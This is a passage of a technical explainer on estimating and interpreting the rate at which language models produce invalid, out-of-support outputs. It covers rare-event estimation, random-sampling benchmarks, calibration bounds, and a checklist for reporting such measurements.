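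For the integer model, the invalid mass is 1.2% at the first digit and zero afterwards. The invalid mass summed over the digits is 0.012 for every sampled output, so a single sample gives the exact failure rate. Counting failures in 1,000 samples would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.34 percentage points.

Miller recommends the same idea for tests with one-token answers, using the probability of the correct token as the score instead of marking a sampled answer right or wrong. If question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, this cuts the variance by two-thirds compared with grading one sampled answer per question.

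With longer outputs the gain is smaller but still useful. For a constant risk of 0.1% over 500 steps, the sums have about a ninth of the variance of simple counting, so 1,000 outputs are worth about 9,000. The advantage disappears when failure is very likely and spread over many steps. At 1% per step, 99.3% of 500-token outputs fail, and nearly all the variation in the sums comes from how long each output happened to survive. The variance is then about 140 times *larger* than with counting. For a constant risk, counting becomes the better choice when R is above roughly 70%. (The constrained run described in the previous section handles this case well, because every output gives the same product.)

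The method requires the decoder's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which rules out services that return only the few most probable tokens. It also requires a way to check whether an unfinished output can still be completed into a valid one. This is easy for a numerical range and possible for many grammars, but impossible when only finished outputs can be checked, for example by running a generated program to see whether it crashes. If outputs cut off by the length limit count as failures, the invalid mass at the last permitted step includes the probability of every token except the end token.

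The sums are averaged over sampled outputs, so the usual standard error applies, clustered by prompt where necessary. They still depend on which contexts the samples reach. If a model is safe in ordinary contexts and dangerous only in one that occurs once in a billion outputs, a thousand sums will almost certainly miss the danger, as would a thousand counts.

### A long tail of errors behind a perfect score

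Liu and colleagues built a simple language in which this happens. A flip-flop string consists of instructions, each followed by a bit. "w" writes the bit to memory, "i" ignores the bit, and "r" reads the memory, so the bit after "r" must match the bit after the latest "w". For example, "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0" is valid, but "w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0" is not.

The models were transformers trained on strings of 512 symbols. The first and last instructions in each string were fixed, and 80% of the others were "ignore". The test set had 1,000 new strings from the same distribution, containing 26,508 reads. The models got every read right, except in a few runs that had not finished learning.

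The error rate per read could still be as high as about 0.01%, by the rule of three. Reads in the same string are not independent, so counting strings is safer. 1,000 strings without a failure only put the failure rate below about 0.3% per string.

The researchers then tested strings that the training process could produce but almost never would. In one set, 98% of the instructions were "ignore", so the model often had to remember a bit for a long time. The probability that a string has only "ignore" instructions between the first write and the last read is 0.6% in this set and about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ in the training distribution. In the other set, only 10% of the instructions were "ignore". The transformers made errors on both sets, and their error rates varied greatly between training runs that differed only in random seed. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, made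 no errors in any of 100 runs.

(The main experiments scored only the bit after each read, so these are not out-of-support rates. But a model that wrote a wrong bit there while generating a string would leave the support.)

Liu and colleagues trained more than 10,000 transformers to look for a remedy. Some forms of regularization reduced the errors by orders of magnitude, but only training on the rare kinds of string came close to eliminating them. Even then, only 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors. Models with perfect scores on ordinary test strings could therefore behave very differently elsewhere in the support.

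### Estimating rates too small to sample

If R is one in a million, 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain no failures. Importance sampling draws instead from a different distribution q, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change by weighting each sample. With p for the model's own distribution,

R = average over samples from q of (p(x) / q(x)) · [1 if x is outside the reference set, otherwise 0]

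Suppose a model of the integers fails only when it writes 7 as the first digit, which happens with probability 10⁻⁶. If q writes a 7 half the time, each failure gets a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. About half of the samples fail and the rest count as zero, so the average is about 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is about 3% of R. Direct sampling would need a billion samples for the same precision.

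The estimate is too low if q never produces some of the model's failures. For example, if the model also writes "!" once in 100,000 outputs and q never does, the estimate is one eleventh of the true rate, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a random prompt would make a particular token the most probable next one, and could run the model only 65,536 times. To check the estimates, Wu and Hilton ran about four billion random prompts and found true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

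Two of the methods used importance sampling, with the model's gradients guiding the search for prompts that favour the target token. The other two fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary prompts and extrapolated into its tail. Importance sampling was more accurate, and the simpler extrapolation method barely beat a constant guess. But importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that gives a particular output, though that output's probability is easy to estimate.

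Their setting is much narrower than that of a typical measurement of R. The prompts consisted of independently drawn tokens, the output was a single token, and decoding was greedy, so all the randomness came from the prompts.

Dorman and colleagues studied whole outputs instead. They had TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, continue a fixed opening for 100 tokens, and they counted text with an unusually high reading age as the rare event. Their sampler starts from one completion, cuts it at a random point and has the model generate a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours extreme reading ages, and reweighting removes the bias this rule introduces.

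In 4.2 million samples, direct sampling hardly went beyond the range of reading ages in the training data. With about the same number of generated tokens, the biased sampler went well past that range and estimated densities orders of magnitude lower. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the estimates furthest beyond the range by nearly 100%, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude of these estimates.

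Reading age suits this method because it changes gradually, so the sampler can use it to track progress towards the event. A checker that only returns "inside" or "outside" doesn't show how close an output is. Dorman and colleagues say that such cases need a smoother quantity that tracks the event. The summed invalid mass might be a good candidate where it is available.

A third approach forecasts rare failures from a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability p that each prompt produces an unwanted output. If "unwanted" means outside the reference set, p is R for that prompt. Most of the risk usually comes from the few worst prompts, so the method uses the ten highest values of p. It converts each value to a score, −log(−log p), and plots the score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as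 high. A straight line fitted to these ten points predicts the highest p in a much larger set of prompts.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, the method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

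An estimate of the failure rate that is accurate only to within a factor of ten is too coarse for comparing two models, but it can be enough to decide whether a failure is likely to happen. The chance of at least one failure in n outputs is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), the same formula as for length, with outputs in place of steps. If each output has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a million outputs have a 63% chance of including at least one failure.

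The forecast assumes that the later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues point out that adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model and that people may start using it in new ways. The flip-flop models show how much such a shift can matter, since tests on strings from the training distribution revealed almost none of the errors that appeared when the mix of instructions changed.

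## Interpreting the rate and comparing models

A low out-of-support rate R means that the model rarely produces anything impossible. A model can reach a low R by learning the rule behind the data, but also in ways that make it useless.

### Three models that never leave the range

The table compares three models of the integer strings with the imperfect model from earlier sections. Each of the three was trained on 400 strings from the range 200 to 599. The first has learned the rule and draws uniformly from the range, the second copies random training strings, and the third always outputs "417;", which is in the training set. The last column gives the total variation distance between each model's outputs and the true distribution.

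| Model | R | Permitted integers it can write | Outputs not in the training set | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the rule | 0 | 400 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Copies training strings | 0 | about 253 | 0 | 36.7% |
| Always writes "417;" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 99.75% |
| Imperfect model | 1.2% | 400 | 37.5% | 1.2% |

The share of outputs not in the training set reveals the copier but can't distinguish it from the model that always writes "417;". If 417 had been missing from the training set, that model would have scored 100% and looked the most original. Counting the integers each model can write distinguishes the first three models. That count would still not detect a model that can write all 400 integers but writes "417;" half the time. Only the distance detects every case, but computing it requires knowing the true frequencies.

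The distance is also hard to estimate from a sample. In 1,000 draws from a perfect sampler, each integer should appear 2.5 times on average, but some appear five times and others never, so the distance calculated from the raw counts is about 26% instead of zero. A chi-square statistic accounts for this random variation. It is the sum, over all the integers, of the squared difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count. For 1,000 outputs, the statistic averages 399 for a perfect sampler, with a standard deviation of about 28. It averages about 1,400 for the copier and is 399,000 for the model that always writes "417;".

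If the support is too large to list, counting repeated outputs is a useful substitute. Suppose each string holds two independent integers from the range, which allows 160,000 combinations. Among 1,000 outputs, a perfect sampler produces about three pairs of identical outputs, while a model that copies 400 training strings produces about 1,250.

If true data never leaves the reference set, R and the distance are related by

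R ≤ distance ≤ R + (1 − R) · d

where d is the distance between the true distribution and the model's valid outputs alone. When R is zero, the distance can still be almost anything, because d can.

A ranking by R alone would put the imperfect model last. Yet if you discard its invalid outputs, the rest follow the true distribution exactly. No filter can make the copier produce the 147 integers missing from its training data. The copier is the better choice only if a single invalid output would be a serious problem and variety doesn't matter.

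### Language models as random number generators

Several studies have prompted language models to sample from a distribution described in the prompt. The reference set is then the set of outputs the prompt allows, which may differ from the support of the training data. These tests still show that a model can stay inside a set while its output frequencies are far from the specified ones.

In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) used two tasks. One prompt asked for uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 with two decimals. The other gave a small grammar with 468 possible sentences, such as "cat liked the dog". They measured "containment" (1 − R), the probability that an output belongs to the requested set. They separately measured d, on a scale where 100% is the average for randomly chosen distributions.

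Containment was generally high, but d fell below 10% only on the number task, and only for the two largest models, LLaMA-30B and LLaMA-65B, when the prompt included at least one example and each number came from a fresh request. On that task, d compared only the first decimal digit. On the grammar, every model struggled to beat the random baseline. Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, had higher containment than the original but matched the frequencies less well, so choosing between them by R would have favoured the worse sampler.

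*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions, with 1,000 samples from each. When a model wrote all the samples in one reply, the median model passed a statistical test on only 7% of the distributions, and the best, GPT-4o, passed on 40%. When each sample came from a separate request, ten of the 11 models failed on all 15.

They also asked five of the models to pick a coat colour from seven equally likely ones, again with 1,000 separate requests. They don't report an out-of-support rate, but each model's percentages for the listed colours add up to 100. The distances below follow from those percentages.

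| Model | Colours used, out of 7 | Most common colour | Distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | blue, 27.8% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7 | blue, 53.8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 | green, 65.5% | 56% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2 | green, 75.8% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2 | green, 98.4% | 84% |

On these figures, R is zero for all five models, yet Llama-3.3 behaves almost like the model that always writes "417;".

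*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these benchmarks, with 448 problems that include named distributions, short random programs and lists to shuffle. The researchers ran each model 100 times per problem at temperature 1 and compared the outputs with 10,000 true draws using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The score, KS@100, is the share of problems on which the test does not reject the model's outputs. Nemotron-3 Super had the highest score of the models, at 32.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.7%, while an ordinary random number generator scored 100%.

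Every model scored 100% when the test used only one output per problem. An impossible value would also pass this test, because even a value beyond all 10,000 true draws has a p-value of 2/10,001, or about 0.0002, and the test rejects only below 0.0001. The score therefore doesn't confirm that each model can produce a value within the support, although the paper interprets it that way.

KS@100 can't replace R either. With 100 outputs, the test rejects only if the cumulative distributions differ by more than about 22 percentage points somewhere. A model that wrote an impossible value 10% of the time, but was otherwise perfect, would nearly always pass. The benchmark also skips a run if the model fails to give a valid answer after five retries, so some unparseable outputs aren't counted in the score.

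Abaskohi and colleagues also compared three small models before and after instruction tuning. They write that tuning slightly improved KS@100, but in their tables the score fell from 16.6% to 13.3% for Qwen3.5-2B, from 11.3% to 2.8% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 17.8% to 16.6% for Ministral-3B. They observe that the untuned models sometimes produce values outside the support, and that tuning reduces this but often reduces diversity as well. This agrees with the result for Alpaca, so R is a particularly poor basis for comparing a tuned model with an untuned one.

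### Why avoiding errors can cost coverage

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* offers a theoretical explanation for part of this pattern. It argues that a model that predicts text well will produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. A calibrated model gives unseen facts about the same total probability as they have in reality. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, much of that probability goes to false statements. The model could avoid these errors by repeating only facts it has seen, but then it would never produce unseen ones.

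Kalai and colleagues generalize this by turning the generator into a judge of validity. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of errors. The judge accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The test is an even mix of true data and random errors, and the judge can go wrong in two ways:

- It accepts an error. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability the model gives to those errors.
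- It rejects a valid string. Let δ be the gap between the model's total probability for the accepted strings and their true probability. The true probability of the rejected strings is then at most δ plus the model's probability for them. The valid strings among them contribute at most |V|/|E| to the model's probability, and errors make up the rest.

Adding these together gives the bound described in words earlier:

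error rate ≥ 2 · (share the judge gets wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

We can also use the size of δ to check training. Suppose we multiply every probability above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is δ in absolute value. If δ is far from zero, adjusting s slightly would reduce the loss, so ordinary training should already have made a similar change.

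For the integers, with more than 400 possible errors, δ is 0 for the model that learned the rule, 0.37 for the copier and 0.9975 for the model that always writes "417;". The last two models therefore avoid errors only by being badly calibrated. Calibration has to be measured on fresh data, because the copier's δ is 0 on its own training strings.

*On the Limits of Language Generation*, cited earlier for its definition of consistency, studies the same tension between avoiding errors and covering the whole target language as the training set grows without limit. For most collections of candidate languages, no generator in a broad class that includes next-token predictors can do both. Consistent generation is possible if the generator may leave out part of the language.

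To illustrate loosely, a learner might not know whether the permitted integers stop or go on forever. If it has seen nothing above 599, it risks an error by writing "600;" but risks missing most of the support if it never goes higher. An example of "600;" marked as invalid would settle the question, and the paper shows that such negative examples remove the obstacle for any countable collection of languages.

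The trade-off disappears for a learnable rule, as the first model in the table shows. Kalai and colleagues also limit the claim that hallucinations are inevitable to base models, which have had only the initial training on text. Later training may worsen calibration. They reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterward. A tuned model with a low R may therefore have avoided the bound by concentrating on fewer outputs, which is another reason to measure coverage.

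### What a high rate shows

An R of about 4% could mean that a model learned the wrong rule, but several other causes would give the same number.

| Cause | Failures | R at half the temperature | Failures in held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leftover probability on every wrong token | Scattered over wrong digits and symbols | 0.1% | 0 |
| Decoder set to temperature 2 | Scattered in the same way | 0.07% | 0 |
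| Model learned 200 to 616 | All from 600 to 616 | 0.7% | 0 |
| True range is 200 to 616, checker uses 200 to 599 | All from 600 to 616 | 0.7% | about 4% |

Only the model in the third row has learned the wrong rule. The first row is the worked example from the section on decoders, where the model has learned the range but still assigns too much probability to values outside it. In the second row, the decoder has increased the frequency of errors that would be very rare at temperature 1. In the last row, the model is perfect but the reference set is wrong.

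Lowering the temperature doesn't identify the wrong rule, because the rate falls in every row. Even with the wrong upper limit, the model writes a 6 as the first digit only 4% of the time, and a lower temperature makes that rarer. The failed outputs themselves are better evidence. If 40 failures in 1,000 outputs all lie between 600 and 616, random leftover probability is not a plausible explanation. But the last two rows produce identical outputs, and only the held-out control can distinguish them.

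If several rules define the support, it helps to report a failure rate for each. Mészáros and colleagues followed a transformer as it learned strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It first learned to put the a's before the b's and only later to make the numbers equal. Halfway through training, its overall R would have been high even though it already followed one of the two rules.

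### Prompts that have already broken a rule

Mészáros and colleagues also used this language to study "rule extrapolation", a model's ability to keep following one rule when the prompt has broken another. In the prompt "bbaab", for example, the letters are already in the wrong order, but the model can still make the number of a's and b's equal by adding one a.

The table shows how often the completed strings had equal numbers of a's and b's, averaged over five training runs. "Chance" is a model that gives every possible next token the same probability.

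| Architecture | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the order already broken |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 66% |
| xLSTM | 100% | 44% |
| LSTM | 100% | 38% |
| Mamba | 100% | 30% |
| Linear model | 20% | 28% |
| Chance | 11% | 15% |

The top four architectures also got the order right every time on ordinary prompts, so their measured R there is zero. On the broken prompts, R is 100% for all five. R doesn't distinguish the transformer from Mamba in either case, although their results on the remaining rule differ widely.

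The figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers report the highest accuracy reached and count only completions in which the model produced an end token. Accuracy also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points for the transformer and 25 for the xLSTM. The linear model scored 100% on order by ending the string immediately, so a model can score well on this test, too, while generating almost nothing.

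The true distribution doesn't define a correct continuation of such prompts, so Mészáros and colleagues propose as a standard an ideal model that would continue them according to the simplest explanations consistent with its training data. Their formal version is uncomputable, and they offer it as a guide to building and assessing models. A test with rule-breaking prompts should therefore state which rule still applies and report the success rate for that rule separately from R.

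### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret R or repeat the measurement. The example is an invented run of the imperfect integer model, trained on 400 strings.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | The exact set and where it came from | Integers from 200 to 599, taken from the script that generated the data |
| Parser | What it accepts, and how it was tested | Digits with no leading zero, then a semicolon; rejects "4!7;", and the range check rejects "731;" |
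| Three counts | Inside, outside and unparseable | 988 inside, 10 outside, 2 unparseable |
| Held-out control | The same checker's result on real data | 0 failures in 1,000 strings |
| Decoder | Temperature, truncation, their order and any constraints | Temperature 1, no truncation, no constraints |
| Prompts | How many, their source, and samples per prompt | One prompt, "x=", with 1,000 independent samples |
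| Length limit | The limit and how many outputs reached it | 8 tokens; no output reached it |
| Rate and interval | R, the method and any clustering by prompt | 1.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.7% to 2.1% |
| Coverage | A measure of variety, with the same measure for real data | 366 different valid integers, against 368 in the held-out strings |
| Novelty | Valid outputs not in the training set, with the same measure for real data | 363 of 988, against 367 of 1,000 held-out strings |
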